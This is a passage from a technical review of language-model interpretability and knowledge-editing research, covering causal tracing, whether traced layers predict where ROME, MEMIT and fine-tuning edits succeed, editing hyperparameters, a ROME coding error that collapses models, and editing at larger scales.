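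The alternative paths suggest that several sets of layers can do the same job. For about a third of the facts, joining the start of the main path to the end of the alternative one still produced the answer. This redundancy could help explain why severing and knockout tests disagree.

Hochman and colleagues state two main limits. Their greedy search takes the best jump at each step and never reconsiders, so it can miss other paths and gives only a lower bound on redundancy. They also don't know whether the models use the deeper paths in normal runs, since these could be leftovers from training that work only when someone forces the computation through them. The 80% figure therefore may not be the share of facts that a model stores twice.

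The depth of these paths also depends on the corruption. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with copies of Merkel's most recent state instead of Gates's, the main paths hardly changed, but the alternative ones ended later, at layer 17.73 on average in Llama and 20.87 in Qwen3. Because the method keeps or skips whole layers, it can't show whether MLPs or attention were responsible.

### What one-at-a-time restoration misses

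Restoring components one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination. If a model needs two MLPs to recall a fact, restoring either one alone does nothing, so both look irrelevant. Removing components one at a time can instead miss redundant ones, because removing one of two MLPs has no effect if either is enough to recall the fact.

In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) look for the set of components with the largest joint effect. GPT-2 XL has 76,800 MLP neurons by their count, too many to try every set, so they assign each component a number between 0 (left alone) and 1 (replaced by its state from a run on an altered prompt). Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together, while a penalty pushes each one towards 0 or 1 and keeps the selected set small.

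Most of their tests concern gender bias. In GPT-2 Small, replacing two attention heads together sometimes had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and sometimes a smaller one. The joint search usually scored higher than the simpler method of ranking components by their individual effects and taking the top ones. With 40% of GPT-2 XL's heads, it scored 0.212 on one bias test, compared with 0.188 for the ranking. The results for Llama-3.2-1B were less consistent. With 10% of its heads, the joint search scored 0.752 to the ranking's 0.279 on one dataset, but 0.366 to the ranking's 0.450 on another.

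The two methods also favored different MLP neurons in GPT-2 Medium, with the joint search selecting more from the first layer and the ranking more from later layers. This suggests that the choice of method can affect localization results, though the finding comes from a bias test. The evidence for facts is thinner. Yan and colleagues show the joint search outperforming the ranking on CounterFact in DistilGPT2, a compressed GPT-2 with only 72 attention heads. A similar search on a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B could show whether the early site looks the same when components are chosen together.

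### Settings that two studies must share

Before comparing the traces of two models, researchers should match these settings:

- **Corruption.** Both studies should use noise or both should use swaps, on the same tokens. Noise needs rescaling so that it lowers the right answer's probability by a similar share in each model.
- **What is restored.** A hidden state, an MLP output and an attention output give different maps, and removing a component is a different test from restoring it.
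- **Window.** It should cover the same share of each model's layers, with single-layer results alongside.
- **Measure.** The logit difference needs the same wrong answer in both models. If the studies use probability, both should normalize it or neither should.
- **Facts.** Both models should know the same facts with similar confidence, and the prompts should not contain the answer.

Few comparisons between separate papers meet these conditions. A rise of 6.6 percentage points in GPT-2 XL, for example, can't be compared with a gain of 0.901 logits in a mixture-of-experts model. Choe and colleagues come much closer because they ran the same tests on all 17 models, but they sampled facts separately for each. Tracing GPT-2 XL and a Qwen model on one shared set of facts, once with noise and once with swaps, would show how much of the difference between them remains when the facts and method are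 the same.

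## Whether the traced location predicts where an edit works

Locate-then-edit methods assume that if tracing finds the layer where a model stores a fact, an edit to that fact should work best there. Meng and colleagues treated their layer-by-layer ROME results as confirmation, because edits generalized best in the middle layers, where the average tracing effect was also strong. When Hase and colleagues tested the assumption on individual facts, the traced layer did not predict where an edit would work best.

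### One fact at a time

They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the MLP layers five at a time and recorded the strongest normalized effect across tokens at each layer. They then edited the fact with ROME at layer 6, its default in GPT-J, and separately at eight other layers between the first and the last.

Their main measure of success, the rewrite score, is the rise in the new object's probability divided by the largest possible rise. In an invented example, an edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88 / 0.98, or about 0.90.

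Facts with a stronger trace at layer 6 were very slightly harder to edit there, with a correlation of −0.13 between trace strength and edit success. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. If the traced location predicted where an edit works, facts with a stronger trace at layer 6 would have been easier to edit there.

Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

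These percentages are less informative than they look because ROME succeeded at almost every tested layer. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. The typical error of the layer-only prediction was 0.073, which implies that the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32. We would expect roughly that much spread if edits scored near 0 at the last layer and near 1 at all the others. The 94.7% therefore mostly reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest, and there was little other variation for tracing to explain.

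The conclusion also holds for measures with more room to vary. For paraphrases of the edited prompt, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. Even this small gain doesn't support using the traced location to predict where an edit works. When Hase and colleagues averaged the scores for the edited prompt, paraphrases and neighbours, edits to facts with stronger traces tended to score slightly lower at most layers.

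### What the averages hid

The 2022 comparison used averages, and two average curves can peak at the same layer even if the trace of an individual fact doesn't help predict where to edit it.

Tracing and editing can favor the same layer on average even when they favor different layers for many individual facts. Suppose half the facts have a tracing effect of 0.8 at layer 5 and 0.1 at layer 17, while the other half have 0.2 and 0.5. The average effect is then 0.5 at layer 5 and 0.3 at layer 17. Suppose also that edits to both groups carry over to 95% of paraphrases when made at layer 5 and 70% when made at layer 17. Layer 5 has both the larger average tracing effect and the better edits, but the second group also edits best at layer 5, although its tracing effect is larger at layer 17.

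In GPT-J, ROME and MEMIT work well at layers 4 to 9, but many of the 652 facts had their strongest trace outside that range, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. This spread depends on the size of the tracing window. With a ten-layer window, the strongest traces cluster at layer 5, and with smaller windows they move towards the two ends of the network. Hase and colleagues attribute this mainly to the way windows are cut off at the first and last layers.

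To check whether facts might be too spread out for the choice of layer to matter, they also selected 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers. The choice of layer explained 92.7% of the variation in edit success for these facts, and the tracing results explained another 0.2 percentage points.

### Editing tasks closer to tracing

An ordinary edit replaces a true answer with a false one, whereas tracing restores a true answer after noise has removed it. This difference might explain the mismatch, so Hase and colleagues designed four other editing tasks. One of their prompts is about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid. The table shows what each task tries to make GPT-J do, and how much of the variation in rewrite scores the two factors explained when the model was edited by constrained fine-tuning of five neighbouring layers.

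| Task | Goal of the edit | Layer alone | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the usual task) | Answer "Sweden" | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Tracing Reversal | Give the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Fact Forcing | Answer "Spain" even when noise hides the subject | 63.4% | 66.6% |

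The traced location was noticeably linked to where an edit works only in Fact Forcing, and only with fine-tuning. When ROME did the same task, tracing added 0.3 points. The lack of a noticeable link in Fact Erasure is the most surprising result, since knowing where a fact is stored should help with removing it.

Fact Forcing differs from the other tasks in using a noisy subject, so Hase and colleagues conclude that the noise creates the link between the traced location and edit success. A plausible reason is that the edit, like restoring a clean state, then has to supply information that the noise removed, whereas an ordinary edit has to override information that is still there. Even for Fact Forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the traces.

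The mismatch also appeared with MEMIT, on GPT-2 XL and on zsRE. It remained when the researchers used a ten-layer window, traced only the last subject token, or located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them. With the original 2022 measures, the correlation at layer 6 was −0.006.

The best layer to edit also depends on how success is measured. Hase and colleagues took texts that GPT-J had written about each subject before the edit and measured how probable they were under the edited model. Edits to later layers generally kept these texts more probable, although the other measures favored earlier layers. Including this measure in the average reduced the early layers' advantage and moved the best region towards the middle.

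These experiments used short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters. Hase and colleagues caution that larger models may behave differently.

### What a successful edit can still show

ROME's success at so many layers fits one part of the 2022 account, the conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. Hase and colleagues suggest something similar: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, an edit to one layer might override what the model has gathered in five or ten others.

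It is unclear whether layers are that interchangeable. Both papers cite a 2021 study of BERT by Zhao and colleagues, but Meng and colleagues cite its finding that reordering layers changes little, while Hase and colleagues cite its finding that arbitrary swaps cause damage. The redundant paths that Hochman and colleagues found are another possible explanation, as is Makelov and colleagues' finding that a rank-one edit can open a route the layer did not use before. Under any of these explanations, a successful edit shows that the layer can influence the answer, but not that the fact was stored there.

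Hase and colleagues still defend tracing as a way to study how models recall facts, which they consider a separate question from where to edit them. Tracing also led researchers to focus on the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

This part of the defence is also limited because, as Hase and colleagues note, nobody had compared tokens fact by fact, which would be stronger evidence. MLPs and attention can both have large tracing effects, so the case for editing MLPs instead of attention also came partly from trying edits to both.

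Tracing may more reliably show roughly how deep in a model edits start to work less well, as it did in Sen Sharma and colleagues' experiments on Mamba.

### Edits at random sites

A successful edit is evidence for a location only if the same edit works less well elsewhere. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a version of Llama-7B trained to follow instructions. It repeated an earlier experiment by Li and colleagues, which had traced truthful answers to 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads.

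The method finds these heads by training a simple classifier on each head's output to separate true from false answers, then keeping the heads with the most accurate classifiers. It then adds a fixed vector to the output of each chosen head while the model writes. Wang and Veitch scored the answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. The score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so a model can't do well by refusing to answer.

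The located heads did far better than 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had hardly any effect. A researcher could have stopped here, with a successful edit and a control.

However, the fixed vectors came from the same activations that had been used to choose the heads, which could favor those heads. Wang and Veitch therefore replaced the vectors with edits optimized directly to make true answers more likely than false ones. These edits worked about as well at the located heads as training the attention output matrices in every layer, but they often worked just as well at random heads. When the researchers tried 24 random heads one at a time, five matched the fully trained model, even though none of the five had an accurate classifier.

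The original contrast therefore seems to have come from a weak editing method that happened to work well on the located heads. A stronger method could produce the same behaviour by editing any of many locations. The same concern applies to ROME, which also optimizes its target vector.

The single-head result is a little less local than it sounds because, according to the paper's formula, the optimized edit writes through only the chosen head, but its strength can depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in that layer. Location also made some difference, since edits through 19 of the 24 single heads did not match the fully trained model.

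Truthfulness is a general tendency, whereas a factual edit has to change one answer and leave related answers unchanged. Random sites might do worse at this stricter task. Wang and Veitch conclude more broadly that successful edits alone can't support a claim about location. Their experiment establishes this because one clear counterexample is enough to show that the inference is unsafe. Comparisons could still provide evidence. If equally well-optimized edits worked at one site and failed at all the others, that site would be special in at least one respect.

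### Choosing layers on newer models

Some researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* traces each model it edits and picks the six consecutive layers with the largest total effect, which are layers 2 to 7 in base Llama-3.1-8B and 3 to 8 in the instruct version. Other researchers have looked for a better way to choose layers.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tested whether one well-chosen layer could be used to edit every fact. They edited GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, mostly with R-ROME, a corrected version of ROME. They tried every layer to find the best one for each fact and the best one for a whole dataset.

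They also propose choosing the layer from gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the model's output. For each layer, the method computes one gradient for the old answer and one for the new answer, then takes their inner product:

score(l) = Σ g_old(l) · g_new(l)

The method computes each layer's score by summing over a sample of facts, then selects the layer with the highest score. A high score means that the weights that strongly influence the old answer also influence the new one. Because the method makes no trial edits, it is at least 30 times faster than testing every layer.

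The table shows how often edits to GPT-2 XL with R-ROME produced the new answer. WikiBio contains much longer texts than CounterFact.

| How the layer was chosen | CounterFact | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | 94.2% | 68.9% |
| Gradients | 95.9% | 74.8% |
| Best single layer for the dataset | 98.7% | 82.6% |
| Best layer for each fact | 100.0% | 89.0% |

The gradient method beats tracing here but closes less than half of the gap to the best single layer on either dataset. Even knowing the best layer for each fact would add only 1.3 points on CounterFact and 6.4 on WikiBio. Some of that gain is luck, since picking the best of many results can raise the score by chance. Locating each fact separately therefore adds little, which fits what Hase and colleagues found.

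Tracing also failed to identify the best layer to edit in Gemma3-12B, released in 2025. Layers chosen by tracing scored 68.2% on WikiBio, compared with 85.4% for the best single layer. Tracing was still better than choosing layers at random in Datta and colleagues' experiments, so it provides some information about where to edit. They also found that the best layers differed between models but changed little between datasets for the same model. But their study compares average scores and does not repeat the fact-by-fact test on a newer model.

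*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports results for two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. Across groups of layers, the rank correlation between average tracing effects and average edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked far beyond the traced region.

How much the layer matters also depends on the editing method. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) criticizes earlier fine-tuning methods for adopting edit sites from locate-then-edit methods without justification. It tests five weight matrices in each of LLaMA3-8B's 32 layers, 160 sites in all. Editing could reliably produce the new answer at most sites, but generalization varied considerably between sites.

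For a model that handles images as well as text, different ways of choosing which layers to edit can give similar results. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares three of them on Gemma3, using a trained network to make the edits. Edits succeeded 94.8% of the time in the last three layers, 95.2% in traced layers and 96.0% in layers chosen separately for each input. Traced layers scored best on one measure of generalization (93.3%, against 91.1% for the per-input choice), and the per-input choice scored best on another (76.3% against 75.0%).

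Some recent papers still assume that the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) edits the layer whose MLP neurons respond most strongly to a fact, together with the two layers beside it. But some layers may respond strongly to almost any input, so a strong response need not mean that the layer stores the fact.

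*Beyond Memorization* (2025) infers where facts are stored from where edits work, rather than the reverse. It edits medical facts in two LLaMA models and Qwen-7B at four bands of layers, finds that layers 4 to 8 almost always work best, and concludes that the models store medical knowledge mainly in their shallower layers. The result is useful for choosing where to edit, and it roughly agrees with the traces of Llama-3.1-8B. But it doesn't establish where the facts are stored because, as Hase and colleagues pointed out, edits can work best in a layer for reasons unrelated to where the old fact was.

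### Predicting an intervention from a small trial

Two 2026 studies extend the question beyond fact editing. In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied steering, which adds a vector to a model's hidden state as it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. They used 3,000 items from nine sets of knowledge and reasoning questions, and tried to predict when steering Qwen3-1.7B would shift the intended answer without damaging others.

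A weak trial push, at a strength of 0.1, best predicted what happened at strengths of 0.25 and 0.5. Measurements of the located direction, such as how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, added little to the prediction. Across three small models, predictions that included the trial scored between 0.80 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The measurements of the direction are not causal traces, so the study does not directly repeat the 2023 test, but it suggests that a weak trial push can be more informative than a description of the site.

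*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) found much stronger evidence of a location, but that evidence did not predict where training would work. The paper studied models that ask for clarification when a request is already clear, such as asking which draft to send when only one fits. In five models from different families, it found a direction in the hidden state at a particular depth that controlled whether the model asked or acted. Changing the hidden state along this direction turned 72% to 100% of the unnecessary questions into correct actions, while random directions changed at most one case in any model.

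They then trained the models to stop asking needlessly, either by changing only the layers around that depth or by ordinary imitation of the corrected responses. Both versions used the same data and training recipe. In Qwen2.5-3B, the restricted version worked consistently and did better than ordinary imitation, which did not preserve the model's other behaviour as required. In three other models, ordinary imitation worked better. In the fifth, Phi-4, the restricted version passed or failed depending on the random seed.

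Zavattari and colleagues wrote a rule in advance that used the geometry of a model's internal states to predict whether the model would benefit from restricted training. The rule failed on the first model from a new family. They revised it before testing more models, and the revised rule also failed.

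## Rank-one and batch edits on newer and larger models

Tracing may not reliably identify the best layer for editing a given fact, but edits could still work on newer models, since ROME succeeded at almost every layer of GPT-J. Most tests use ROME or MEMIT and, as in 2022, count an edit as successful if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one.

### How MEMIT writes thousands of facts

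ROME edits one fact by changing one matrix. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) changed the method in two ways so that it could edit thousands of facts at once.

One was to loosen the requirement that the edited matrix return exactly the new value for the new key. MEMIT minimizes the total squared error over the layer's existing memories and all the new ones. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys, and the columns of R are the gaps between the desired outputs and the current ones, the change to W is

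Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C summarizes the layer's existing keys, as in ROME, but MEMIT multiplies it by a constant λ that sets the weight of the old memories. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, with a strict constraint in ROME and a soft one in MEMIT.

For a single new fact with key k, ROME closes the whole gap between the current output and the desired one, while MEMIT closes a share q / (1 + q) of it, where q = kᵀC⁻¹k. If q is 4, that share is 80%. Making λ eight times as large reduces q to 0.5, so the edit closes only a third of the gap but disturbs other memories less.

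The other change was to spread each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8:

1. It searches for a hidden state at layer 8, at the last subject token, that makes the model predict the new object.
2. It changes the MLP in layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between this target and the current hidden state at layer 8.
3. It runs the model again, measures the remaining difference and changes layer 4 to supply a fifth of it. It continues upwards in this way until layer 8 supplies whatever is still missing.

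If every layer supplied exactly its share, each would contribute a sixth of the original difference. Measuring the difference again after each step corrects for layers that contribute less than their share, and for how each changed layer alters the inputs to later layers.

Meng and colleagues chose the GPT-J layers with the severing test from their earlier work. Freezing the MLPs changed the traces a lot up to layer 8 and less above it. For GPT-NeoX, they chose layers 6 to 10 without showing a new trace. They number layers from zero, as editing code usually does, which probably explains why they give ROME's default in GPT-J as layer 5 and Hase and colleagues give it as layer 6.

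The table shows their CounterFact scores after 10,000 edits.

| Model and editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| GPT-J, ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| GPT-NeoX, unedited | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 |
| GPT-NeoX, MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 |

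MEMIT lowered each model's specificity by about ten points, and it worked nearly as well on GPT-NeoX as on GPT-J, which is less than a third of the size. ROME scored about as well as ranking the two objects at random. It had worked well for up to ten edits but had begun to fail by 32. Fine-tuning scored fairly well on efficacy, but the fine-tuned model could no longer write normal text.

Meng and colleagues also varied where they edited GPT-J. Spreading the edits over more layers improved all three measures, while editing late MLPs or attention gave considerably worse results.

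### Copied layers and trial edits

Researchers who applied these methods to newer models often skipped causal tracing. Many of them use EasyEdit, an open-source toolkit with a default layer for each model. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used it in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* to run ROME on Llama-2-7B at layer 5, the same layer number as in GPT-J, although Llama-2-7B has 32 layers and GPT-J has 28. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements, also uses EasyEdit's default layer instead of causal tracing.

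Other papers edit somewhat different layers. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (2024) edits layer 6 of Llama-2-7B with ROME and layers 4 to 7 with MEMIT. Both choices are one layer higher than those it uses for GPT-J. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) runs MEMIT on layers 5 to 10 of a LLaMA model. It selects these layers using probes, which are small classifiers that test what information a layer contains.

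*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) took its MEMIT settings for Llama-3 and Mistral from Llama-2-7B because the models are similar in design and size. It then cited Hase and colleagues as a reason to choose the layers again by testing edits. The layers chosen this way were 4 and 5 in Mistral-7B and 2 to 4 in GPT-J, where the original range was wider and higher.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) is an exception because it repeats the 2022 procedure on a new model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. It edits layers 3 to 10, where the effects of severing the MLPs and severing attention differed most. It also compares eight ranges of layers on the same 1,000 CounterFact facts.

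Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024) ran the most systematic search for the best layer to edit in a Llama model, in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* They edited 1,000 CounterFact facts at every layer of Llama-3-8B, each on a fresh copy of the model. Layer 1, the second from the bottom, had the best combined score. It was also the best layer in Llama-2-7B, although earlier work had recommended layer 5.

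At layer 1, ROME reached an efficacy of 100.0, a generalization of 98.1 and a specificity of 85.7, and MEMIT scored almost the same. Single edits therefore work about as well as in GPT-J, where ROME scored 99.9, 99.1 and 78.9. Without the unedited model's specificity, it is hard to tell how much damage the edits did.

The paper also makes a mistake in reporting these scores. Exactly the same numbers appear in an appendix table about MEMIT with batches of 1,024 edits. The appendix rows are probably the misplaced ones, because the scores in the next row of that table are much worse.

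### Settings that can look like a failed replication

That appendix table still shows how much MEMIT depends on λ. The rows below are for batches of 1,024 edits at layer 1 of Llama-3-8B.

| λ | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.5 | 89.0 | 53.0 |
| 50,000 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 73.2 |
| 100,000 | 88.0 | 81.7 | 80.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 33.2 | 31.2 | 87.6 |

Someone who tried only the last setting would conclude that MEMIT fails on Llama-3. Meng and colleagues used 15,000 for GPT-J. On Llama-3, a value near that gives specificity about 20 points lower than 50,000, the value Yoon and colleagues chose. A low score on a new model is therefore weak evidence against the method unless the researchers have tuned it for that model.

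Yoon and colleagues then varied the batch size from 16 to 4,096 edits. Larger batches generally lowered the scores, specificity most of all. When they made 4,096 edits in total, one large batch did worse than several smaller ones, and batches of 1,024 did best. But they had tuned λ for batches of 1,024, and a given λ protects old memories less as a batch grows, so the tuning may have favored that size. They also edited only one layer, so the experiment doesn't test MEMIT's method of spreading edits over several layers.

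Other papers report conflicting results on batch size. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) also reports that MEMIT gets worse as batches grow from 100 to 500 edits, on models including Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), MEMIT does best with all the edits in one batch and declines sharply as the batches shrink. The best batch size seems to depend on the rest of the setup.

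*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* compares Llama, Mistral and Qwen on the same test. It includes AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT that only makes changes that should preserve a sample of existing knowledge. The table shows how often each model wrote the new answer after 3,000 CounterFact edits, which is a stricter test than comparing the probabilities of the new and original answers.

| Editor | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
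|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 71.9% | 37.8% | 68.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 94.3% | 6.7% | 32.2% |

The editor that works better on Llama works much worse than the other editor on Mistral and Qwen, so a result on one model of this size is weak evidence about another. The researchers tuned the batch size but otherwise kept each editor's official settings, so some of the failures on Mistral and Qwen may come from unsuitable settings rather than a difference in where the models store facts.

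### Single edits that wreck a model

Average scores can also hide rare edits that badly damage a model. Yang and colleagues used ROME to make each CounterFact edit on a fresh copy of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, and counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse. Of the 21,919 edits tried on each model, 77 caused a collapse in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama-2-7B.

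In the worst GPT-J case, one edit raised the model's perplexity from 50 to 184,391. Accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 75% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 61% to zero.

The usual measures can completely fail to detect general harm to a model. After an edit that changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL had a perplexity of 6,275 but a perfect specificity score. An edit that changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto did no general harm but had a specificity score of zero.

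Two papers independently traced the problem to the same fault in ROME's code: *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) and *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by Yang's group.

ROME is supposed to use k′, the average key over randomly prefixed prompts, throughout. In some places, the code used the key from the bare prompt instead, here called u. It therefore computed the column vector Λ as

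(v′ − Wu) / (k′ᵀ C⁻¹ u)

where k′ should stand in place of u both times. The row vector, (C⁻¹k′)ᵀ, was unchanged. When u and k′ are similar, the mismatch does little harm. But the correct denominator is large whenever k′ is large in the units set by C, whereas the faulty one can be close to zero if the two keys point in different directions.

In the earlier two-by-two example, W and C are the identity matrix, k′ is (1, 0), v′ is (0, 2), and the correct Λ is (−1, 2). If the bare key u is (0.01, 1), almost at right angles to k′, the denominator is 0.01, the numerator is (−0.01, 1), and Λ becomes (−1, 100). The edited matrix still returns (0, 2) for u, so checking the edited prompt at this layer would not reveal the problem. But the output for any other key that overlaps with k′ can change greatly.

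Yang and colleagues measured these denominators in real edits. In GPT-2 XL, the denominators averaged 0.04 for edits that caused a collapse and 9.60 for ordinary edits. The numerators differed by a factor of only about two.

Nearly all the harmful edits in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had a one-token subject at the very start of the prompt, such as "Canada" or "Minecraft". The first token in these models can attend only to itself, and its key differs greatly from those of later tokens. When random text is placed before "Canada", it is no longer the first token, so k′ is an ordinary key while u is a first-token key. When the subject has several tokens, ROME uses the last one, which is never first in the prompt, so the two keys are similar.

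Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B did not have this problem because their tokenizers put a special start token before every prompt. When Yang and colleagues removed that token, all three models collapsed on the same kind of edit, so the token had protected these newer models, rather than their size or training.

Llama-2-7B's 21 failures instead involve subjects that end in a full stop, such as "Joe Garagiola Sr.", and nobody has explained why that matters. The denominators were tiny there too, however, and using k′ throughout stopped the collapses in all three models. In GPT-2 XL, the highest perplexity after any of the harmful edits fell from 26,085 to 70.7, compared with 68.8 in the unedited model. The failure therefore came from a coding error, not from model size or ROME's mathematics.

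The correction prevents the damage, but the edits that used to cause it still mostly fail. Their efficacy was 5% in GPT-2 XL, 31% in GPT-J and 19% in Llama-2-7B, because the edit is now made for k′ while the test prompt produces u. Putting random text in front of the test prompt as well raised efficacy to between 91% and 100%. This is a workaround, since a user would have to know which prompts need the added text.

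The correction changes little for ordinary facts. Across 5,000 single edits in GPT-J, Gupta and colleagues report scores of 99.7 for efficacy, 99.1 for generalization and 80.6 for specificity, close to those published in 2022. Using the bare key throughout also worked, with slightly lower generalization, so using the same key everywhere matters more than which key is used.

The effect on repeated edits was much larger. After 5,000 edits to one copy of GPT-J, the original code had an efficacy of 62.4 and the corrected code 97.9. The error therefore probably explains at least part of ROME's poor showing against MEMIT at 10,000 edits. Specificity with the corrected code was still only 59.5, so the correction doesn't make ROME safe for long sequences of edits.

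*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) finds that MEMIT is less vulnerable to a single destabilizing edit. This may be because the denominator in MEMIT's formula for one fact is 1 + q, which can't fall below 1. But when Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make the harmful edits one after another, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B both collapsed within 60 edits.

### Why most tests stop near 8 billion parameters

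Before the first edit, ROME and MEMIT must estimate the matrix C from Wikipedia text for every layer they will change. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this originally used about 44 million tokens per layer. On a single GPU, the computation took about 6 hours per layer for GPT-J and 8 for Llama-2-7B, or 36 and 40 hours for all the layers that MEMIT edits. Larger models take longer.

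Most of this work is unnecessary. The editor needs to invert the matrix, which requires roughly as many independent keys as a key has entries. If keys had two entries, for example, the single key (1, 0) would give a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), which has no inverse. Adding a second key such as (1, 1) would make the matrix invertible. GPT-J's keys have 16,384 entries, so the minimum is about 16,000 tokens instead of 44 million.

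The minimum gave poor edits, but twice the minimum matched the full computation in GPT-J. Llama-2-7B needed about ten times the minimum and, for small batches, a small correction term, because many of its keys were nearly redundant. Gupta and colleagues recommend ten times the minimum in general, which is less than 0.4% of the original amount and takes minutes. They tested this on models of up to 7 billion parameters and did not examine sequential editing.

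The size of the matrix depends on the length of the keys, not the size of the sample. Doubling that length quadruples the matrix's size and, with standard methods, multiplies the computation needed to invert it by about eight. According to *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, researchers rarely use locate-then-edit methods on models larger than about 7 billion parameters because of the resources such matrices require.

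None of these studies uses a locate-then-edit method on a dense model larger than the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. The larger models in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) are only Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-14B. Cost can't be the whole reason, because Meng and colleagues edited GPT-NeoX in 2022 with two workstation GPUs, using half as many text samples and lower numerical precision. Habit may matter too, since a new editor is easiest to compare with older ones on the models those were tested on.

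### Fine-tuned edits in models of up to 72 billion parameters

*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* goes well beyond that size with a different method. Earlier editing studies usually fine-tuned a model on one fact until the model had memorized it, then moved on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. The new method goes through the whole set of facts repeatedly in small batches, as ordinary training does. Switching one existing fine-tuning editor to repeated passes, with no other change, raised its success rate on 1,000 zsRE edits in Llama-3-8B from 75.3% to 99.7%.

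The method trains only one part of the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, trial edits worked best on W, the second MLP matrix, in layer 6 (the seventh layer, counting from zero). Repeating the search on much larger models would have taken too much compute, so the researchers tried using either the same layer number or the same relative depth. By relative depth, the seventh of 28 layers in the 7-billion-parameter model corresponds to the twentieth of 80 in the 72-billion-parameter model.

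Choosing the edit layer by the same layer number and by proportional depth both worked on 1,000 zsRE edits, with at least 98.6% of edits succeeding at every model size. At 14 billion parameters, generalization was 78.8% with the same layer number and 77.9% with proportional depth. At 32 billion, proportional depth worked better. The two rules never differed by more than about three points in generalization, so the exact layer mattered little.

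Model size had a clearer effect than the choice of rule. Generalization was 83.4% at 7 billion parameters but only 65% to 70% at 32 and 72 billion. In the largest test, the researchers made 100,000 edits to the 72-billion-parameter model. The success rate was 99.8%, but generalization fell to 57.6% and the average score on general tests fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

None of this tests ROME or MEMIT at 72 billion parameters. The method is like ROME only in the kind of matrix it changes, and it doesn't use a causal trace, keys or a rank-one formula.

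The choice of layer mattered much more for RLEdit and UltraEdit, two other editors that the researchers moved from Qwen2.5-7B to the 14-billion-parameter version. RLEdit trains a separate network to produce weight changes, and UltraEdit calculates them directly. The table shows how often their edits succeeded.

| Editor | 7B | 14B, same layer numbers | 14B, proportional depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLEdit | 37.3% | 8.9% | 30.5% |
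| UltraEdit | 44.1% | 12.5% | 34.2% |

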